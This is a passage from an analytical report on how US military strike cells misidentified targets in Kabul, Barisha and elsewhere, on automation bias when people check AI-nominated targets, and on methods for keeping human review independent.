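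A timely warning about the children could have delayed the missile, but the strike cell still would not have known who Ahmadi was. If he had come home to an empty courtyard, the cell would have seen no bystanders in its last look, and the missile would still have killed an innocent man. By 16:51 the cell was checking only whether it was safe to attack the car, and had stopped checking whether it was the right one.

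### From "righteous strike" to apology

The missile produced a larger fireball than the strike cell expected, and the cell took this as a sign of explosives in the car. Central Command announced "significant secondary explosions" that day. Its investigators later thought the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car, although they could not rule out a small amount of explosive. Independent experts who spoke to reporters doubted there had been a second large blast, because nearby trees still had leaves and the surrounding structures were intact. As with the containers, observers had seen something real and interpreted it to fit what they already believed.

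In January 2023 the New York Times published details from Central Command's investigation after obtaining 66 partly redacted pages under freedom of information law. According to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*, six of nine witnesses said they had learned soon after the strike that it might have killed civilians, one after about 20 minutes and another after about 25. Within three hours, analysts had concluded that three children were dead.

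Central Command first said it had "no indications" of civilian casualties. In a second statement, about six hours after the strike by McKenzie's account, it acknowledged that there might have been some. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, nevertheless called the strike "righteous" and said it had killed an ISIS facilitator. Officials could accept that children had died and still believe the driver was a bomber, because the deaths did not by themselves show that he was innocent.

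On 11 September, after the Times had published its evidence about Ahmadi's day, a senior official told NPR that Central Command still regarded him as a legitimate target, and that the only uncertainty was whether he had joined the plot willingly or under duress. The idea that he had been coerced, like the idea of human shields in Uruzgan, let officials accept facts that didn't fit their original belief without giving it up. McKenzie abandoned that belief six days later.

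Hina Shamsi, an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer who represents the family, said the file showed that military personnel "saw what they wanted to see and not reality". The published passages support her claim that they misread what they saw, but fear would explain the misreading just as well as desire. Her complaint about the delay is harder to answer, because the Pentagon left its allegations against the dead man uncorrected for 19 days.

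### Said's review

The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, ordered a review of Central Command's investigation, and Said presented the review's results on 3 November. He found no violation of law and blamed "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), he also cited the heightened threat.

Said used "confirmation bias" to describe how the strike cell interpreted what it saw on screen in light of its intelligence. The cell had reports of a plot, connected them to the wrong house, and then interpreted Ahmadi's behaviour to fit them. Said kept most of the intelligence secret, so outsiders cannot tell how specific the reports were. More specific reports would make it easier to understand why the cell believed them, but stranger that nobody noticed how poorly Ahmadi matched.

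He made three recommendations for strikes in cities under time pressure. He wanted the military to adopt procedures that reduce confirmation bias, including red teams, and to review how it checks for civilians before a strike. He also wanted the people involved in a strike to share more of what they knew while it was under way. Zenko objected that investigators had recommended such things many times before, and some of the recommendations resemble the proposals that followed Uruzgan and Deir ez-Zor.

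Just Security criticised Said for confining his recommendations to self-defence strikes and treating Kabul as unique. Other drone strikes use the same techniques for deciding who is a combatant and whether children are present. Said's caution makes sense for mistakes caused by the shortage of time, but not for the failure to recognise an aid office, which could also happen in a slower operation.

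### Whether the review excused individuals

In Amnesty International USA's *U.S. Military Denies Misconduct Involved in Kabul Drone Strike* (2021), the organization's Daphne Eviatar says "'Mistakes were made' is insufficient" and accuses military leaders of leaving long-standing problems unaddressed. Just Security called Said's treatment of the failure to notice the children "remarkably generous".

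Said had defended the strike cell at his briefing, before either criticism appeared. He said that everyone in the cell had a "genuine belief" that the car was an imminent threat, and that the strike was "an honest mistake" but not criminal conduct or negligence. CBS News reports that he left any discipline to the chain of command. In December, Austin accepted advice from McKenzie and another general not to punish anyone.

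The sincerity of the belief is a good argument against the claim that the cell knowingly killed civilians, but whether there was negligence depends on whether people took reasonable care in forming that belief. Said concluded that they had, but much of the evidence is classified, as is the further evaluation in the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022).

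If the strike cell followed its procedures, and these did not require anyone to identify the office or argue against the prevailing interpretation, punishing its members would have fixed little. By that reasoning, responsibility lies with the commanders who approved the procedures. McKenzie said he was "fully responsible" for the strike, yet he also helped decide that no one would be disciplined for it.

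### The 2022 plan and the 2023 instruction

On 27 January 2022 Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm across the US military. The Department of Defense published its *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) that August, with 11 objectives. The fifth called for "deliberate and systemic measures to mitigate the risks of target misidentification", including measures against confirmation bias. The plan stated that "misidentification can result from cognitive biases".

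Human Rights Watch (2022) welcomed this part of the plan and a new presumption about reports of civilian harm. It said that commands had routinely denied such reports but would now assume they were "more likely than not" accurate.

Several of the plan's measures closely matched the errors in Kabul. The plan required the combatant commands, which run American operations in each region, to publish policies on positive identification (PID) that addressed bias. The policies had to cover the sources of an identification and how certain it should be about a target's location and function. In Kabul, connecting the reports to a house was a question of location, and recognising an aid office was a question of function. The plan also called for standard terms for levels of certainty, which might have helped the Uruzgan crew and screeners, who used "possible" loosely.

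The plan relied on red teams for internal challenge. It described red teaming as "an independent function" and said a team could serve as a "devil's advocate" and "generalized contrarian". The Army was to set up a school to train them. But the plan gave commanders wide discretion. Red teaming would be a deliberate step in targeting only "at times", and smaller tactical units could form a team ad hoc.

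The planned staffing was also thin. Eight commands would each get two red team posts at first and four later, with four more at each subordinate headquarters responsible for strikes. Four people working 40 hours a week provide 160 hours, less than the 168 in a week, so a team of that size could not keep one person on duty around the clock, let alone join every strike cell. It could write procedures and train others, but a cell like the one in Kabul would usually have had to find a dissenter among its own members.

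The Department of Defense's instruction *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), which took effect on 21 December, turned much of the plan into standing policy and assigned the work to particular officials. It made the Secretary of the Army responsible for maintaining the school as the department's "primary red team training organization". On misidentification, it required the department to collect and share better information about "the locations and functions of civilian objects", and to keep in touch with aid organisations, partly so that those groups could report where their premises were. If a current record of the aid group's office had reached the strike cell, it could have changed how the cell interpreted most of Ahmadi's day.

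By October 2024, the department had filled nearly all of its 166 planned positions, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict (2024). The department had also set up a steering committee, a policy directorate and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which was to study past incidents and help commands learn from them.

In March 2025, however, American news organisations reported that the department, now under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, intended to close the center and the policy office. Congress had written the center into law in 2022, so the department could cut its staff and work but could not repeal its legal basis. The October 2024 staffing figure therefore does not show how many people were still doing this work in 2026. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan Fact Sheet* is now marked as historical, but the same notice appears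 on other old pages and does not show that anyone has formally withdrawn the plan or the instruction.

The red teams and PID policies belonged to the combatant commands, so they could in principle outlast the center. Under the fifth objective, the center was to review whether the military's existing training against cognitive bias needed to improve. The plan scheduled that review for the fiscal year beginning in October 2024, and reports of the closure came five months into that year.

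## Checking a target that a machine has nominated

In Uruzgan, at Deir ez-Zor and in Kabul, people made the first mistaken judgment and other people failed to correct it. The US military now also uses software to search drone video and satellite images. Some of what the software finds becomes a nomination, which is a proposal to attack a particular person, vehicle or place. A human still makes the final check, but the label now comes from a machine, and people treat a machine's label somewhat differently from a colleague's.

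### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two ways it causes mistakes. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, for example by approving an attack on a bus that the software labelled a missile launcher. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert, for example by not looking for children because the software marked none.

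Automation bias inflates the odds a checker starts with, and confirmation bias then distorts what he sees. Suppose three in four of a program's nominations are right, so the odds that any one is right are three to one. A checker who believes the program is right 19 times in 20 starts at 19 to one. He then examines a picture so blurred that a launcher and a bus would look the same, so it should not change his odds. But because the program has labelled the object a launcher, he mistakes a shadow for a launch tube and doubles his odds to 38 to one. Telling him the program's true error rate would correct his starting odds, but he might still misread the shadow.

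The label can also affect where an analyst looks. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) describes an early demonstration for Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for applying AI to surveillance. The software put a white dot on the screen whenever a chosen kind of object appeared. A dot helps a tired analyst find a truck, but it may also distract the analyst from the people beside it.

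The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, can be just as deadly. It means rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment even when the machine is more reliable. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Distrust of a machine therefore makes a mistaken attack less likely only when the machine has wrongly identified something as hostile.

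Distrust is also not always a bias, since users can have good reason to doubt the software. Special operations troops in Somalia disconnected Maven's first software because they found it useless. They later found it could sometimes help, but Kraus reports that more than half of its detections were still wrong.

People may distrust machines more on moral questions than on factual ones. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, one participant wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and others accepted the machine's information but not its moral reasoning. Approving a nominated target can kill people, but the nomination looks like a factual claim about what an object is, so people may not distrust it in the same way.

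### Advice from a robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how far people would follow a machine's advice when it had no basis. They told participants that the task simulated drone warfare and reminded them that mistakes could mean killing children. In each of 12 rounds, eight images appeared for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian.

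A robot then agreed or disagreed with the participant's answer. The participant could keep or change it before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had said that it could make mistakes, but nobody told the participants that its responses were random.

| | First experiment (135 people) | Second experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
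| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people changed their answers 67.9 per cent of the time when a talking humanoid disagreed with them and 65.1 per cent when a plain machine disagreed in a text box.

In both experiments, people who kept their answer after the robot agreed also became more confident, by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The robot agreed at random, so its agreement should not have made them surer. This added confidence may matter more than the changed answers in a last look before a strike, because a checker who already thinks he sees a launcher will feel even surer when the software has labelled it one.

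Giving way to a better-informed partner is sensible, however. Someone who is 65 per cent sure of an answer should change it if an independent partner who is right 80 per cent of the time gives a different one, because the first answer then has only about a 32 per cent chance of being right. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at the task well above their own. Their mistake was to assume without any evidence that it was competent, although the same assumption would have helped them if they had been working with a good machine.

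Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they did not test soldiers. They found that participants changed their answers less often when they had initially identified civilians, so people were somewhat reluctant to kill on the robot's advice.

### Cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn had already run a test that more closely resembled military work, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, and published the results in 2024. Reliance on AI did not fall steadily as people learned more about it. Kahn and colleagues liken this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident.

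In May 2025 the researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. In their 2026 paper, they compare the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They describe the study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

Participants used an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with some features hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, they received a second opinion after answering and could keep or change their answer. The opinion came from either an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and was right or wrong at random.

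The researchers measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the guide. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all these trials, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets would follow it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

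Cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4 per cent of the trials compared with 45.1 per cent. The researchers count this as algorithm aversion but acknowledge that some people may simply have been confident in their first answer.

It is not clear that military training explains the difference. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the public 52 per cent, so the cadets may have needed less advice, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The public had also taken the test in 2022, before chatbots became common. But the cadets responded sensibly to what they heard about the adviser, changing their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when they heard it was well tested and 4.6 per cent when they heard it was not. Comparable members of the public hardly distinguished between the two.

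These rates are far below the roughly 60 per cent in the robot experiments. The most likely reason is that participants in the aircraft test could compare the picture with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had to rely on their memory of the symbol. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so this is not certain. But it fits the human cases, in which most of the people who resisted a wrong label had something to check it against, such as the lawyer in Kandahar who asked for a distance.

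In both experiments, participants gave their own answer before they heard the machine's, so they had a view to defend. Someone checking a nomination usually sees the machine's label first and may never form a separate view. The results could therefore understate how much a label influences a real checker.

### Experts who make the same mistake as the machine

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a person and a machine err in the same direction. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with a real AI model's estimate on the screen. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images.

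The researchers then examined cases in which an expert's first and second estimates were both wrong by more than five percentage points. When the model's figure was within 15 points of the expert's first estimate and wrong in the same direction, a ten-point increase in the model's figure was associated with a rise of about 6.0 points in the final answer, compared with only 2.5 points for the same increase in the expert's first estimate. When the two figures were further apart, the rises were 4.3 points for the model's figure and 4.7 for the expert's. Experts thus seemed to rely more on the model when its figure supported their mistake.

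The evidence for this is weaker than those numbers make it seem. When two figures are close together, it is hard to tell statistically which one the final answer followed. The researchers also left out cases in which the second estimate was accurate, which excluded experts who had corrected themselves. They cite a more straightforward study of doctors diagnosing ear infections. When an AI agreed with a wrong diagnosis, almost none of the doctors changed it, and these cases made up two thirds of all the errors.

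When software agrees with a doctor's reading of an image, the doctor has little reason to reconsider. But the same unclear image may have misled both, which would make their agreement much weaker evidence than it seems.

For half of the images, the pathologists had a ten-second countdown, and the picture blurred after three quarters of that time. The researchers expected this to strengthen confirmation bias. Instead, the pathologists relied more on the software overall but showed less preference for advice that matched their first estimate. They may not have had time to form much of a view to confirm. If the same holds for targeting, shortening a check would reduce confirmation bias but increase automation bias. This inference is tentative, because the study had only 28 pathologists and earlier research found that criminal investigators under time pressure held more firmly to what they already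 believed.

### What "human confirmed" can mean

Suppose software nominates 100 targets and is wrong about ten. One checker forms her own view of each target and catches eight of the ten mistakes. Another starts from the software's label and catches only two. Both approve all 90 correct nominations.

| Check | Approved | Wrong among those approved | Odds that an approved target is right |
|---|---|---|---|
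| No human check | 100 | 10 (10%) | 9 to 1 |
| Checker who inherits the label | 98 | 8 (8.2%) | 11.25 to 1 |
| Checker who forms her own view | 92 | 2 (2.2%) | 45 to 1 |

In both cases the records would show that a human had confirmed every target. A commander who assumed that the checker had formed her own view, when she had adopted the label she was given, would overestimate the odds fourfold.

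The approval rate would not reveal the problem either. A 98 per cent rate may result from poor checking, but a careful checker would also approve 98 of 100 nominations if the software had made only two mistakes and she had caught both. Telling these cases apart requires finding out what was at the targets, which militaries often cannot do after an attack.

Better software does not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. A checker who rarely finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking for one. If improved software made four mistakes in 100 and a checker who had relaxed caught only one, three would remain, more than the careful checker missed with the worse software.

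A checker who distrusts the software may reject real targets. If she caught eight of the ten mistakes but also rejected 40 of the 90 correct nominations, she would approve 52 targets, two of them wrong. She would cause no more mistaken strikes than the careful checker, but some of the 40 real targets she let go might then kill soldiers or civilians. Her commander might respond by ordering staff to trust the software more. Kahn and colleagues warn that such an order could cause mistakes even if no individual checker had automation bias.

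Someone who carefully checks a machine's nomination can still accept its mistake. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional scenario, software scores a man seven out of ten for likely membership of an enemy force. The military treats a score of seven or more as membership. An analyst has three minutes to review his social media posts, contacts and movements before confirming the score. Even with more time, she would be reviewing evidence that the software had selected. She could catch a bad translation or a weak inference, but she might never see the facts that would clear him.

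### Barisha, October 2019

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special operations forces raided the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the village of Barisha in northwestern Syria. US aircraft also attacked a van on a nearby road, killing two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and wounding their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat, who lost his right hand. Barakat says the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

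Seven years later, the journalist Namir Shabibi linked the attack to Project Maven in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), an article published jointly by The Intercept and Airwars. Shabibi writes that most American surveillance was trained on the compound when Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack. The Airwars version, *Maven's dawn* (2026), credits a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson with disclosing Maven's role.

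The military's account comes mainly from an internal report of June 2020. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) describes that report. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had just fought other people. It turned towards al-Baghdadi's compound, with American soldiers about 344 metres ahead. The troops watched it drive 165 metres and did not try to stop it. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road 15 to 20 metres in front of it. The van kept going, and the aircraft hit it.

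The report concluded that the men had shown hostile intent by ignoring the warning. Central Command called the use of force "appropriate, necessary and proportionately scaled". It maintained that the men were combatants, but NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020) notes that the military found no weapons.

The van's failure to stop was very weak evidence that the driver was attacking. NPR calculated that, even at 15 miles per hour, the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. If 95 per cent of attackers and 90 per cent of innocent drivers would fail to stop in that time, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, which barely raises the probability of an attack. The military could have defended the strike better by pointing out that the van was heading towards soldiers and that waiting might have endangered them.

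The rest of the military's case is also weak. A pilot took secondary explosions as a sign that the van carried weapons, as the strike cell in Kabul later did with Ahmadi's car, but investigators reported that they could not establish what had exploded. An official first said that the van had fired on American helicopters, but according to a later email it had not. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex for any intelligence that the men were combatants, but Central Command found no record that anyone had written it. The reviewers apparently never contacted Barakat. *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, a Just Security article by an Airwars employee, reports that they also discounted photographs because they lacked metadata, although social media companies routinely remove it.

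In late July 2024, Central Command said a second review was "nearing the end", as NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024) reported. Shabibi says the military never released the results.

Much less is known about the software's part in the strike than about the strike itself:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Troops watched the van before an aircraft fired warning shots | The military's 2020 report, as described by NPR |
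| Maven detected the vehicle after human observers had missed it | Manson's book, as reported by Shabibi |
| The commander called in the attack after the detection | Shabibi |
| The software labelled the van hostile | No published evidence |
| The commander gave the software's output too much weight | No published evidence |

As far as anyone has shown, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and people then decided that it was hostile. Shabibi calls the strike an "AI-powered attack", which goes further than the evidence, because a program can detect a van without nominating it as a target. NPR's detailed account of the military's report does not mention Maven.

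The detection could still have contributed to the mistake. During a dangerous raid, an alert about an unnoticed vehicle can easily seem like a warning of an attack, even if the software has identified only a vehicle. It also forces a quick decision that nobody would otherwise have had to make. At 15 miles per hour, the van would have covered the 165 metres in about 25 seconds, leaving little time to find out who was inside. But this is an inference about how the commander may have reacted. Without the detection, the van might have passed harmlessly, or the soldiers might have noticed it later and fired with even less time to think.

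### How US forces review machine nominations

Maven has grown from a tool for searching drone video into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines many sources of intelligence on one digital map. In an interview for Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson says it takes in about 179 data feeds and that every US combatant command has it. Central Command, which has used it in the war against Iran, told her that AI tools help generate "points of interest". Its commander has said that AI cuts some processes from hours or days to seconds.

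People still decide what to attack. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Manson considers this vague and says it implies supervision rather than a human decision. The phrase does not specify how long a person must look, or whether they must consult anything besides the software's evidence.

Little is public about how the review works in practice. Jon Bateman, the interviewer and a former Pentagon adviser who studies AI, says he is not sure exactly how the military is using it in Iran. An officer quoted in Manson's book recalled agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Kraus takes this as a sign that humans now play a smaller part in targeting. The officer could have been careless, or the targets could have been obvious, since an experienced officer may need only a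 second to recognise a tank in an open field. Knowing how often the officer rejected a nomination, and how many of the accepted ones were wrong, would help show which explanation is right.

The number of targets gives some idea of the pressure. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and adding language models had raised it to 5,000.

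According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven before the war to do with 20 people work that had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Twenty people who spent an eight-hour shift only checking nominations would have 9.6 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, or just under two minutes for each of 5,000. The real times may be quite different, because planners had probably studied many of the targets in Iran before the war, several people may review each target, and the strike totals do not show how many targets the software nominated.

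In September 2026, after a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, had drawn attention to AI targeting, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not ensure human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military mainly uses these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. If he is right, someone who stops to investigate a doubtful nomination may look like an obstacle, as the analysts did to the Marines in Sangin.

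Early reports said that Israeli officers had only seconds to review people nominated by a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, longer checks would have changed little, because the commanders had already accepted a certain number of mistakes.

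Supporters of Maven argue that it can also prevent mistakes. During one early raid, its software detected someone hiding in bushes whom human screeners had missed. After the 2021 Kabul strike, in which Maven played no part, a member of its team wrote that the ten victims would have lived if the military had deployed AI on drone video sooner. Software that detected the child two minutes before the launch might have prevented it. But it would not have shown that Ahmadi worked for an aid group unless it also had access to a record of the group's office.

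The evidence does not yet show whether Maven has reduced or increased civilian deaths overall. Shabibi found no sign that it reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where such harm rose after Maven arrived. But the military keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted, so researchers cannot rule out other causes for the rise, such as more frequent attacks.

### How far Uruzgan is a guide

A gunship's crew, not a machine, found the Uruzgan convoy, and a frightened airman on the ground called it bad. The case is still relevant to machine nominations because the Predator's crew heard that label before they looked and were asked to find weapons that would justify a strike. More screeners did not widen the camera's view, and Geographical Imaginations describes the suspicion as gathering "interpretive momentum". Extra reviewers would add just as little to the checking of a machine's nomination if they all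 saw the same image with the same label.

The comparison is misleading in other ways. The crew knew that American soldiers might die if they were wrong, and they could have asked the JTAC why he thought the vehicles were hostile. A program may give no reason for its label that a checker can question. But the checker can reject the label without having to contradict a worried colleague. The mistake in Uruzgan concerned one convoy, whereas a program that confuses water tankers with fuel trucks may repeat the error wherever it finds them.

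The biggest difference between Uruzgan and a quick check of a machine's nomination is time. In Uruzgan the suspicion grew for hours, as it does in Rabin and Schrag's model. A check that lasts a few seconds provides hardly any new observations to misread, so the outcome depends largely on how much the checker trusts the first label. Uruzgan is therefore a better guide to what could happen when a crew follows a machine-nominated vehicle all morning than when an officer accepts nominations one after another. The last two minutes in Kabul are a closer comparison for that officer, because the strike cell had already accepted the label on the car and looked at the courtyard too briefly to notice the children.

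## Ways to keep the last look independent

Someone who hears a label before looking at a picture can hardly avoid using the label to interpret it. Some proposed remedies temporarily withhold the label from the observer, and others help doubts reach the person who decides. The best tests of these remedies come from police forces, forensic laboratories and hospitals, so they are only a rough guide to what would work in a strike cell.

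### Describing the scene before hearing the label

A fingerprint examiner who has just studied a suspect's print may find its features in a smudged mark from a crime scene. Sequential unmasking guards against this by having the examiner study the mark and write down what it shows before seeing the suspect's print. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, applies similar reasoning to video, saying that investigators should ask witnesses whether they recognise anyone in the footage, not whether they can see a particular suspect.

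An observer taking a last look could get the video and a map without hearing that the people are hostile. The Predator crew in Uruzgan, by contrast, heard that the vehicles were hostile before they looked for weapons on the video.

Knowing the expected answer affects even trained examiners. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17 per cent of their earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The effect can be much larger when a suggested answer accompanies the image. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust. When later ones were wrong, accuracy fell from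 about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

These experiments show the harm a label can do, but not how much of that harm a blind first look prevents. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested a blind first look with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI's answers from the start. The other eight recorded their own judgments first, then saw the AI's answers and could revise. The accuracy figures below cover the findings on which the researchers expected experts to disagree least.

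| | Saw the AI's answers from the start | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 139 seconds | 152 seconds |

Judging before seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy by four points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right. If those differences held for targeting, a blind first look would reduce total errors only if more than a third of labels were wrong. But approving a wrong target is usually worse than rejecting a right one. If it is five times as bad, a blind look does more good than harm when more than about one label in eleven is wrong. With so few participants, both differences could be due to chance.

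The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgments, and only about 5 per cent of those that conflicted with the AI. Asking an observer to commit to a judgment before seeing the label therefore protects her judgment from the label's influence. But it may also make her defend that judgment, so someone else should compare it with the label.

A larger trial found no overall advantage in judging first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who saw an AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent on average, and those who gave their own first scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. The AI on its own did at least as well as the doctors, so they had good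 reason to follow it. A commander who knows that a label is that reliable gives up useful information by hiding it, but the first labels in Uruzgan came from people who could not see who was in the vehicles.

Software could also serve as the fresh observer, but it needs blinding too, because withholding an earlier opinion is safer than telling a model to ignore it. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 21 versions of eight AI models 61 published medical cases, with and without a doctor's opinion, and told them to do their own analysis. The share of answers with at least three diagnoses in common with the doctor's list still rose from 65.8 to 93.5 per cent when the models could see that list. When the doctor's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models also left it out more often, by 5.4 percentage points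 on average. The effect ranged from nothing to 29.8 points, and several of the models that did the most reasoning before answering were little affected.

A blind look could have helped in Uruzgan at 05:38, during the dispute over children. The crew welcomed a review of the video, but the screeners who had made the report were the ones who reviewed it. An analyst new to the mission could have replayed the same two minutes and said how tall the people near the SUV were and what they were doing. This would have required one more analyst on a night when the officer in charge at Hurlburt was already adding staff.

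The usual objection is that observers need context to understand what they see. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes this as a persistent argument in forensic science and reports a reply from the researcher Bill Thompson. He modelled how examiners reach decisions and found that irrelevant information can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person when it lowers the examiners' threshold for declaring a match.

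Thompson's reply covers only irrelevant information, and the intercepted Taliban radio calls were relevant. But the observer could hear about them after writing her description. The commander can then count the calls once, in his starting odds, and her description once, as new evidence. She should have local knowledge from the start, such as where the roads lead and when people pray, because it helps her interpret the scene without suggesting a conclusion.

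### Saying beforehand what would count against the target

At 07:08 the JTAC asked the crew to tell him if the vehicles turned south, a turn that would have supported his theory that they were flanking the team. With one more sentence on the radio, he could also have asked the crew to tell him if the convoy passed the last road back to Khod. Setting the test in advance makes it harder to explain away the result, as the crew did each time the convoy passed a turning.

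In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026) tested related instructions on 293 current and future German police officers. The officers read about a real Dutch murder case in which a court had convicted an innocent man. Half named the most likely suspect, while the others set out two possible versions of events. They all then received evidence that the innocent man could hardly have reached the scene in time. Some had to list how this evidence supported their first answer, and others how it contradicted that answer.

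The instructions did not change the officers' opinions of the man. On a scale from 0 to 100, all four groups rated his guilt between 42 and 45 on average. But officers who had looked for contradictions were more likely to propose next steps that would test their assumptions. This result is less certain, because two people who classified a sample of the proposals agreed on only 56 per cent of them.

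An earlier experiment by the psychologist Barbara O'Brien, which Lenz and colleagues cite, had a better result. Telling people to try to disprove their first theory reduced the bias, while only asking them to think of alternatives did not.

Even if the instruction improves only the next step, it could matter a great deal to a drone crew. The pilot could have kept believing the convoy was Taliban and still asked the sensor operator to hold the camera on the SUV.

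### Analysis of competing hypotheses

A former CIA officer, Richards Heuer, designed a more elaborate method called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, then marks whether each piece fits each explanation. The most likely explanation is the one with the least evidence against it, regardless of how much evidence supports it.

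Intelligence agencies recommend the analysis of competing hypotheses, but controlled tests have found little benefit. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to receive half a day's training in the method or none. The analysts then judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man probably belonged to. Of those using the method, 36 per cent chose the right tribe, compared with 33 per cent of the others.

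The trained analysts often departed from the method. Only five of the 25 relied solely on contrary evidence, as the method requires. Nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own table, while every untrained analyst whose working the researchers could check was consistent. The method also does not account for starting odds, and only three trained analysts considered how common each tribe was, compared with 13 untrained analysts. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) also compared newly trained analysts with untrained ones from the same intake, and its results suggest that the method may make probability estimates less accurate.

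Researchers also tried the method in the battleship explosion experiment. According to Dhami and colleagues, it reduced confirmation bias among people who had not worked in intelligence but not among those who had, and it made neither group more willing to switch to another explanation.

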